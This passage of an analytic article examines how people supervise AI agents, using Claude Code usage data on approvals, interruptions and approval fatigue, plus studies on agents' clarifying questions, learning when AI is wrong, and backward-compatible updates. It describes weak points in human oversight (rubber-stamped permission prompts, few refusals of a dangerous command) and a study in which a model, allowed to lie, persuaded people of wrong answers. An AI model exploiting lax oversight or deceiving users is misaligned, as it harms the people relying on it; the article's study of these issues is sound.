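The basic unit for Claude Code is the turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To find out why turns stopped, Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

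Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading this data, so they had a Claude model judge how hard each task was and why each stop happened. They checked its judgments against the company's internal data where they could.

### Approving less and interrupting more

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
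| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user checks each command before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches it, and steps in when something goes wrong.

The figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Suppose that the change of habit accounts for the whole rise in interruptions. Let *m* be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each step, and *a* the percentage when approval is automatic. If neither rate changes with experience and sessions are equally long, then

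$$0.8m + 0.2a = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6m + 0.4a = 9$$

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21, so people would have to interrupt 21% of turns when the agent runs freely, but only 1% when they approve each step. Anthropic doesn't report the two rates separately. If the gap between them is smaller, something else must also be raising the number of interruptions.

Harder tasks are a likely reason that experienced users interrupt more often. Users interrupt more on complex work, and Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on more of it.

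The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users finding a setting they had always wanted. Self-selection could also matter. Anyone who signed up after September 19 and reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have liked automation from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from self-selection, but the published curves group users by session count.

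The models also changed during the study. People reached their 750th session late in the period, when they may have had a better model that deserved more trust. Anthropic found that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This is some evidence that better models were not the only cause, though it concerns the length of turns and not approval.

Better models probably don't explain why outside users interrupted more, since a better model should, if anything, need fewer interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

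More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, though some of them may still be watching closely.

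### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless permission prompts tend to start approving them without reading. This is called approval fatigue, and it closely resembles alert fatigue in hospitals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate for commands proves little by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were safe and useful. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests that they do look closely when asked about the direction of the work.

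In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product.

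Even so, a catch rate anywhere near this low makes the prompts a poor use of people's time. Suppose reading a prompt takes five seconds and one command in 1,000 is dangerous (both figures are invented). Users would spend about ten hours reading prompts for every dangerous command they stopped at a catch rate of 13.6%, and almost 28 hours at 5%. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

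The product change was to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it in March, after the period that the autonomy study covers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It was still optional then for Enterprise customers and on several cloud platforms, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Anthropic's later documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

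The new default could help test Anthropic's account of how supervision changes, because new users on these plans no longer begin by approving every step. If they interrupt about 9% of turns from their first week, the old settings probably explain much of the earlier rise. If they start near 5% and increase from there, experience or self-selection probably matters more. The comparison will be imperfect because the reviewing software will block some actions that a user would otherwise have interrupted.

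### How often the agent asks

According to Anthropic's study, Claude Code stops with a clarifying question over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. On the hardest tasks, its questions are also over twice as common as interruptions by users. Accounts of the study differ on which comparison they give. The Decoder gives the first, while Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives the second.

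Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asks questions in 16.4% of turns and interruptions occur in 7.1%. If those figures are right, the agent asks questions in less than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

Anthropic also lists the agent's most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
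| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Some of these stops have little to do with doubt. An agent without a password has to stop even if it is sure of its plan. But stops over choices and vague requests, which together make up 48% of the total, mostly concern what the user wants, like the kitchen robot's question about the two bowls.

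Claude stops to ask more often on hard tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". Anthropic adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often it stops.

The need for questions also grows with difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question is needed in 10% of easy turns and 40% of hard ones, and that the agent asks one in 8% and 16% respectively, and only when it is needed. The agent asks twice as often in hard turns, but it asks only 40% of the necessary questions, compared with 80% in easy turns. It misses 24 questions per 100 hard turns and 2 per 100 easy ones. Anthropic's data doesn't rule out a pattern like this.

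### Tests where the model should ask

Researchers can count missed questions only in cases where they know a question was necessary. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from pictures. In one set, toy blocks hide an object that the model has to identify. The model can name an object, decline to answer, or make a request such as "move the blocks". After a useful request, the model gets a new picture and another turn.

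The 22 models tested identified 79.8% of objects in clear pictures, but only about 17.5% when they had to ask for a better view first. For objects behind blocks, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, got none right. Larger models weren't consistently better at asking than smaller ones. Hints that a request might help raised the average to 25.8%, which is no better than guessing. With these hints, the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns in 16% of cases.

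In another experiment, De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. Models that had rarely asked chose these even less often. The models that had asked most kept asking, and one chose absurd requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for sensible ones. These models apparently chose any request over saying they didn't know, so a count of questions can mislead.

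Training helped considerably. A model scored 1 point for a right answer, *r* points for a useful request and nothing for anything else. By Chow's rule, the model then does better to ask whenever its chance of being right is below *r*. With *r* at 0.75, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 11.0% to 38.6%. With *r* at 1, a useful request always scored at least as much as an answer, and the model made about 15 requests per picture and rarely answered. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, rose from 4.5% to 40.7% even with *r* at 1, so the right reward seems to depend on the model. The training used only two of the seven kinds of picture, but both models also improved on the others. Their accuracy remained far below the 75% to 81% they could reach on clear pictures.

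In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to an agent's daily work, using 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, each paired with an instruction. In about six out of ten cases, the agent should have consulted the user because something had gone wrong on the screen, the next step was sensitive, information was missing, or several options fit the request. Existing agents identified the type of situation in 47% to 61% of cases, compared with about 40% for labeling every screen normal.

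The 13 agents did worst when the problem lay in the user's request. If information was missing or several options fit, they took the right action at most 24% of the time, and some never did. On sensitive steps, the best agent was right 81% of the time. After training, a version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) identified 80% of situations correctly. A larger trained version took the right action in 73% of cases with missing information and 48% of cases with several options, without getting worse on normal screens. But the test was small. Judging by the percentages, only 14 of the test screens seem to have had missing information.

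Neither test included Claude Code or any programming, and many of the models are small or old by now, so we can't use the results to estimate how many questions Claude Code fails to ask. But they show that a model can be good at a task and still fail to ask for the one thing it needs. The VeriOS agents were weakest on vague requests and open choices, the kinds of problem that account for nearly half of Claude Code's stops. Those stops include only problems that Claude Code noticed.

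### Questions the agent never asked

Anthropic's data can't show how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't. When the agent guesses what the user meant and carries on, the record looks like an ordinary turn. A wrong guess that nobody notices is a silent failure. Having Claude classify the turns doesn't solve this, because a model that missed an ambiguity while working may miss it again while reviewing.

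Interruptions give a rough estimate of how often users catch failures. If people interrupt 7.1% of turns on the hardest tasks, and 32% of those interruptions supply missing context or a correction, then people interrupt about 2.3% of turns for those reasons. The 32% covers tasks of all kinds, so it may not hold for the hardest. A question from the agent might have prevented some of these interruptions. The estimate excludes mistakes that users found after the agent had finished or never found.

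Missed questions are also harder to catch when fewer people are watching. In the sample of actions by customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Most mistakes in this sample could have been undone. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

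To measure the problem directly, researchers could take 1,000 real coding requests from users who consent, remove one essential detail from each, and count how often the agent asks for the missing detail. They would also need to run the complete requests, since an agent that asks about everything would get a perfect score on the incomplete ones.

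## Experiments on how people learn when a machine is wrong

People who use a coding agent mostly have to find out for themselves where it tends to guess wrong. Researchers can study this kind of learning in the laboratory, where they decide which cases the machine gets wrong and know the best choice in every round.

### A machine that is wrong about small circles

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test how people learn an error boundary. Objects move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. A machine called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which does the job without Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing.

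The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could only learn when to trust Marvin. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive when *p* is above 80%. This is Chow's rule again, but the person applies it instead of the machine.

In one version, the objects differed in size, shape and color, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player lost money on a small red circle and soon began to override Marvin on small red circles. But she kept accepting small blue ones and lost money on three before she overrode those too. Then she accepted another small red circle. After that mistake, she worked out that color made no difference, and from then on she chose correctly. The five mistakes cost her 80 cents,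 as much as she earned from 20 good decisions.

For a while, her mental model was too narrow because it covered only the red circles. A mental model can also be too broad, for example if a player distrusts Marvin on all small objects. The next table compares the two models over 200 objects, assuming two sizes, two shapes and two colors in equal numbers.

| What the player believes | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
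|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin is always right | 150 | 50 | −$2 |
| Marvin is wrong about small red circles | 150 | 25 | $2 |
| Marvin is wrong about all small objects | 100 | 0 | $4 |
| Marvin is wrong about small circles | 150 | 0 | $6 |

A person whose belief about when the machine is wrong is too broad earns twice as much as one whose belief is too narrow, because accepting a wrong answer costs four times what accepting a right one earns. If the two amounts were equal, the person with the narrow belief would earn more.

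### Errors that people can learn

Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary. Players earned more when one rule described all of Marvin's errors, such as "red squares", than when it took two, such as "red squares and small circles". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, even if the extra features had nothing to do with the errors.

The number of possible rules helps explain both results. Three features with two values each allow 12 two-feature rules such as "small circles". Five features allow 40, and ten allow 180. If Marvin's errors follow two such rules at once, even three features allow 66 pairs of rules. A player has to rule out most of these after seeing a few dozen objects.

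In other versions, the errors were partly random. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, and about no others, the share of players who made the best choice still rose to 100% over time. The 70% version was harder, and in many of the rounds when Marvin was right, fewer than half of the players trusted it. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

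The payoffs may partly explain that last result. In cases the rule didn't cover, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of 4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors in those cases. A player who had just lost 16 cents for no visible reason gave up little by overriding every answer. So the experiment doesn't show whether people failed to find the rule or decided it wasn't worth using.

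The results probably also overstate how well players learned. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That would also have removed people who tried but didn't learn.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn. Suppose one model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, scattered so that nobody can predict them, and another makes 70, all on handwritten forms. An operator who has noticed the pattern and catches 90% of the second model's errors misses only 7, though checking the handwritten forms takes time. Developers don't always have this choice. A language model that gets one question right and a nearly identical one wrong is closer to the hardest version of the game than to the version with errors on small circles.

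### What a confidence score is worth

In Bansal's game, the player had to work out from the object whether Marvin was likely to be wrong. Many systems also report a confidence score, which may be too high or too low. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

Two hundred participants watched colored dots move on a screen for one second. An AI then stated which color had the most dots, with a confidence between 0% and 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. There were equal numbers of dots of each color, so nobody could check the answer by looking. The AI was right half the time, and participants could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence meant.

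Each participant did 50 trials with one of four kinds of confidence score. With standard scores, the best strategy was to believe the AI when its score was above 50%. The threshold was 75% with overconfident scores and 25% with underconfident ones. Reversed scores were high when the AI was wrong and low when it was right.

| Scores | Judgments right, trials 1–10 | Judgments right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
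| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The AI's overconfidence misled people at first. They believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten. By then they did as well as people who had standard scores from the start.

The reversed scores were much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% of participants in each of the other groups. The group's average was 69%, so if the 44% were right about half the time, the others were right about 84% of the time, nearly as often as people with standard scores.

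These scores were unusually informative. The scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, and an ideal judge could have reached 97%. When researchers measured GPT-3.5's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions, it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 75% of the time. People would presumably need many more than 50 trials to learn how reliable such a weak signal is.

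### One lesson in numbers

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model with two changing quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, is a person's general tendency to believe the AI. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much weight the person gives to its confidence. If the AI reports a confidence of *c*, the person's estimate *v* of the chance that it is right follows from

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

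After each answer, the person compares this estimate with the result *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both quantities then move in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α set the size of the steps and can differ after right and wrong answers. For example, a person with overconfident scores might start near the average, with *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.7. If the AI reports 90% confidence, the last logarithm is 2.2 and the right side of the first formula is 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.2 = 2.14, so the person thinks the AI has an 89% chance of being right.

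The AI is then wrong, so the surprise is −0.89. The estimated learning rates after an error in this group were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, so *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.41 and *w* falls by 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.10. The table also shows what would have happened after a right answer, when the rates were 0.29 for baseline trust and 0.55 for sensitivity.

| | *b* | *w* | Belief in an answer at 90% | Belief in an answer at 50% |
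|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.60 | 0.70 | 89% | 65% |
| After a right answer | 0.63 | 0.83 | 92% | 65% |
| After a wrong answer | 0.19 | 0.60 | 82% | 55% |

A mistake made at 90% confidence is more surprising, so it changes the person's beliefs more. It also lowers their trust in answers given at 50% confidence, because baseline trust applies to every confidence score.

By the end of the experiment, people shown overconfident scores had learned to distrust middling scores but still believed very high ones. Their average *b* was −1.9 and their average *w* was about 2.8. At those values, they would give an answer scored at 50% only a 13% chance of being right, and one scored at 90% a 99% chance.

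With reversed scores, *w* has to become negative. It reached −2.15 among the people who learned and 0.01 among those who didn't. So the non-learners had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign, but hadn't started treating it as a bad one. According to the model, they adjusted their sensitivity far more slowly than the learners did, about 30 times more slowly after the AI's errors. These learning rates describe the difference between the groups but don't explain it, because the researchers estimated them from the same choices they used to divide people into learners and non-learners.

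### Late, partial or missing feedback

Both experiments gave people immediate and certain feedback on every case, which many workplaces don't provide. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. Frequent errors also made learning faster. Their AI made about 25 errors in 50 trials, while a system that is right 95% of the time would make that many in 500 cases, on average.

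Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people rely on a language model without feedback. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much people then relied on the model.

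When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed helpful models 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, which Jones and colleagues interpret as no advantage for models with a good record. People do not seem to have learned from the conversations themselves whether their model was helpful.

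Feedback didn't always protect people either. The first of the four experiments used GPT-4.5, gave feedback, and ended with a question that the person had been unsure about. The model persuaded 61% of people on that question, even after it had been wrong four times in a row. These people knew it was unreliable, since they rated it as wrong much more often than others rated the helpful model as wrong. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so an ordinary assistant might persuade fewer people when it is wrong.

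*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar result for much simpler advice. An AI recommended "Over 21" or "Under 21" to people who got no explicit feedback, and on the whole they showed no sign of learning over time.

Feedback often comes late in medicine. In the hospital example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor gets a prediction of whether a patient will return within 30 days. If she sees 20 patients a day, she will have made about 600 decisions before she has the full results for her first day's patients.

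Her feedback is also incomplete because she can enroll at-risk patients in a special care program. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would return without extra help. She enrolls all 100, and the program prevents half of the returns. Only 30 patients come back, so the software seems to have been right about 30% of them when the true figure was 60%. A more effective program would make the same predictions look even less accurate.

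Sometimes people get feedback only when they follow the machine's advice. A recruiter who distrusts a program when it recommends applicants without a degree, and so rejects them, never sees how they would have done. If her distrust is too narrow, she will hire some of the wrong people and discover her mistake, but if it is too broad, like that of a player who overrides Marvin on every small object, nothing will correct it. People can therefore remain too suspicious of a system even after years of using it.

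### After a few confident errors

Even with perfect feedback, a short run of bad answers can affect people long after it has ended. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw an AI's answer to each of 60 made-up questions, along with its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then learned the result. For one group, the confidence scores were informative throughout. Another group got ten ordinary questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with high confidence, then 45 ordinary ones.

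The group that saw the five errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for the other group. After the errors, they also earned less per question, 4.0 cents compared with 5.2. A third group saw the AI give five correct answers in a row with low confidence. Their bets fell much less, but they earned almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table covers only the questions after them.

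| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Right decisions, up to question 40 | Right decisions, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's decisions improved again toward the end of the experiment, but their bets hardly recovered. They had relearned how to use the scores but had not regained the confidence to bet on them. A single error had no statistically significant effect on betting.

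Some of this caution was reasonable. Given the experiment's settings, people would have seen about three right answers with a confidence above 70% before the five errors began and about 12 more afterwards, for a total of about 15 right out of 20. Nobody had told them that the errors were over.

It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. The experiment took 6.7 minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. The size of a bet also measures how sure people are of their own decision, though the paper treats it as a measure of trust in the AI. Someone who is certain the AI is wrong should also bet 10 cents.

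### From one task to the next

In another version of the betting experiment, the AI made confident errors only on math questions or only on trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other type, so people only partly distinguished between the two.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines this with more varied tasks. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants completed ten rounds of each task and received feedback after every round.

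If people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. For example, suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar task with an estimate of 35%. They would start planning trips with estimates 15 to 20 points apart, although they would be using the same system for the same task.

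Biswas and colleagues consider this a departure from rationality because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants didn't know how the AI's abilities were related, and a system that fails badly at one task may well be worse at others. Still, people who use one chatbot for everything risk carrying trust from a task it does well to one it does poorly.

Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose someone estimates that a machine is right 70% of the time, based on the equivalent of ten observations, seven of them right. After one more error, the estimate should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. A person who adjusts half as far ends up at 67%.

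That average is misleading because people usually made no adjustment at all. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the same 7,200 rounds and found that people left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of them. When people did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they expected.

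People may learn something and still leave their estimate unchanged, because they round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by two points. But those who never moved it in any of the 30 rounds were off by about 30 points at both the beginning and the end of a task, so they weren't just people who had been right from the start. Everyone else's average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

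If everyone adjusted their estimates too little, more feedback would eventually be enough. But people whose estimates don't move may need feedback in another form, such as a running count of how many answers the system has got right. Biswas and colleagues recommend testing such summaries but haven't yet done so.

### Telling people what the system can do

Someone who already knows a system's weaknesses can tell its users about them. In Bansal's game, one sentence about small circles would have saved the player 80 cents. *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn, 2025) examines guidance focused on capabilities as a way to deal with the shortcomings of uncertainty displays. A display only shows users that an answer is doubtful, while guidance might help them decide what to do about it.

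Guidance should work best when the error boundary is simple, because a simple rule is easy to state. Simple boundaries are also the easiest to learn from experience, but if errors are rare, guidance can spare people the hundreds of cases they might otherwise need to learn the rule. For more complicated boundaries, Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that records and summarizes a system's errors as the user encounters them, so that the user doesn't have to remember them all. Somebody would still have to find out which answers were wrong.

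Drivers who read about the limits of their cruise control tended to forget the limits they never encountered on the road, so operators may need practice as well as written guidance. An employer could collect old cases with known outcomes, let new operators decide whether to accept the system's answers, and show them the result after each decision. Li and Steyvers's participants typically finished their 50 trials in about nine minutes. At work, the same number of errors from a system that is right 95% of the time might take weeks to appear, and the operator might never learn about some of them.

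A practice set like this would need many more errors than real work contains, which could make operators too suspicious. In the model from Li and Steyvers, people learn from each error what the scores mean, but their baseline trust also falls. The trainer should tell operators how often the system is wrong in normal use, and could finish with cases in which errors are as rare as they will be at work.

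## Updates that raise accuracy and lower team performance

An operator learns where one version of a system makes errors, and an update can change where they occur. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnosis program most helpful with older patients. An update raises the program's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new errors on older patients without the doctor knowing. Suppose the old version made 50 errors per 1,000 patients, all on younger patients, and she caught them because she always checked those patients' results. If the new version makes 20 errors per 1,000, all on older patients whose results she doesn't check, she goes from missing none to missing 20.

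### Marvin after the 75th object

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested how an update that raises a system's accuracy affects team performance. They used an assembly-line game in which a machine called Marvin recommends whether an object is defective. Players judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75, and an update then raised its accuracy to 85%. A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes how the three groups of players differed.

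In the first group, the error boundary stayed the same. The second group got a compatible update, which shrank the boundary, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares only, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. The third group got an incompatible update, and Marvin began to fail on objects that players had learned to trust it with.

Earnings rose while players learned the first boundary, then leveled off. They dropped after the incompatible update and later leveled off again. Over the rest of the game, players with the incompatible 85% version did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%. Players who got the compatible update did better than those with no update.

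In both groups whose boundary changed, the new rule involved three features instead of two, which made it harder to learn. Only players with the incompatible update had to learn it, since those with the compatible update could ignore it and lose nothing. Some of the trouble that players had with the incompatible update may therefore have come from the harder rule rather than from the incompatibility.

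### What a new error costs

The game's payoffs help explain the drop. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earns nothing for overriding Marvin. The table shows hypothetical earnings, not experimental results, for a player if all of Marvin's errors moved to objects on which she used to trust Marvin.

| Per 100 objects | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per object |
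|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, player knows the boundary | 80 | 0 | 3.2¢ |
| Compatible update, player doesn't adapt | 80 | 0 | 3.2¢ |
| All errors elsewhere, player doesn't adapt | 65 | 15 | 0.2¢ |
| Either update, player knows the new boundary | 85 | 0 | 3.4¢ |

In the third row, the player still overrides Marvin on the 20 objects he used to get wrong, although he now gets them all right. She accepts his other 80 answers, 15 of which are wrong. The update costs her 3 cents per object until she adapts, and can earn her at most an extra 0.2 cents per object after that.

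Each new error costs 20 cents, because the player loses 16 cents instead of earning 4. Each corrected error earns her 4 cents, but only after she has learned to accept the answer. So an update has to correct five old errors to make up for one new error that the player doesn't expect.

### The compatibility score

A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. To measure how well an update avoids them, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right:

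$$C = \frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}$$

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 85, with 70 cases in common.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 |

The score is 70/80, or 0.875, with ten negative flips. A model of the same accuracy whose errors were unrelated to the old model's would score about 0.85, because it would be right on about 85% of the cases the old model got right. An operator's knowledge of the old model would therefore transfer only slightly better than it would to an unrelated model. With the game's payoffs, a player who didn't adapt would earn 1.2 cents per object.

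Bansal and colleagues also computed the score for three kinds of real data. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They did this with logistic regression, the type of formula the parcel sorter uses, and with a neural network.

| Prediction | AUC, logistic regression | Compatibility | AUC, neural network | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
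| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in the hospital? | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every replacement had a better AUC, but the one with the lowest score, 0.40, got 60% of its predecessor's right answers wrong. If the old classifier was right about 70 patients in 100, the new one was right about at most 58 (28 of those 70, plus the other 30). The AUC can rise while the number of right answers falls, because it measures only how a classifier ranks patients, not the threshold it uses to separate yes from no. Part of the incompatibility may come from a different threshold, which would be easier to fix than a change in what the classifier has learned. The jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than most real updates.

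### A penalty for new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of the old model. It reduces a loss, which for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the new model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, called dissonance, on the examples that the old model got right. With a weight λ on the penalty, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} (1+\lambda)\,(-\log p) & \text{if the old model was right} \\ -\log p & \text{if the old model was wrong} \end{cases}$$

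If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, the ordinary loss is 0.51. With λ at 1, the loss doubles to 1.02 if the old model got that example right.

The weight λ trades accuracy for compatibility. If the new model can either keep one right answer from the old model or correct two old errors, but not both, ordinary training favors the two corrections. When λ is above 1, the one old answer counts for more than the two corrections together, so the new model keeps it and gets one fewer answer right than it would with ordinary training.

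In the tests on the three kinds of data, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further gains reduced it much more. Microsoft concludes that developers can at least choose a somewhat more compatible update without a significant loss of accuracy.

Training the new model to copy the old one's probabilities also copies the old model's mistakes. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of only 20%, the penalty for deviating from that probability is lowest when the new model also assigns 20%. Bansal and colleagues tried copying only where the old model was right. This leaves out the mistakes but still copies poor confidence scores, so a new model that could give a right answer a probability of 90% is pulled toward the old model's 55%. The plain penalty for new errors did better than both kinds of copying on all three datasets.

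### Compatibility for one user

A negative flip doesn't harm a user who never sees that kind of case or who would have overridden the machine anyway. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who specializes in moles on the face. An update that raises a program's accuracy on all moles from 70% to 90%, but lowers it to 60% on faces, makes the program worse for this doctor.

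Their remedy gives extra weight in training to the cases in one user's history. They tried eight ways of doing so and used separate data to choose the best one for each user. To compare the results, they plotted accuracy against compatibility and measured the area under the curve.

In one test, the models predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, with each student treated as a user. Personalizing the update gave seven of the ten students listed a better trade-off between accuracy and compatibility, and three a slightly worse one. One student's trade-off improved by about 307%, but the median improvement was about 10%. Students whose histories differed most from everyone else's tended to gain more, probably because a general update already suits a typical user. Personalizing for groups, such as people with the same family relationship in census data, helped less.

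No one used these models in the tests, so the results don't show whether personalized updates improve anyone's decisions. Martinez and colleagues also shuffled each history so that future cases would resemble past ones. A doctor who moves to another clinic would lose that advantage. Each user would need a separate model, which is feasible for the small decision trees in these tests but would require far more resources for a large language model.

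### Language models that lose right answers

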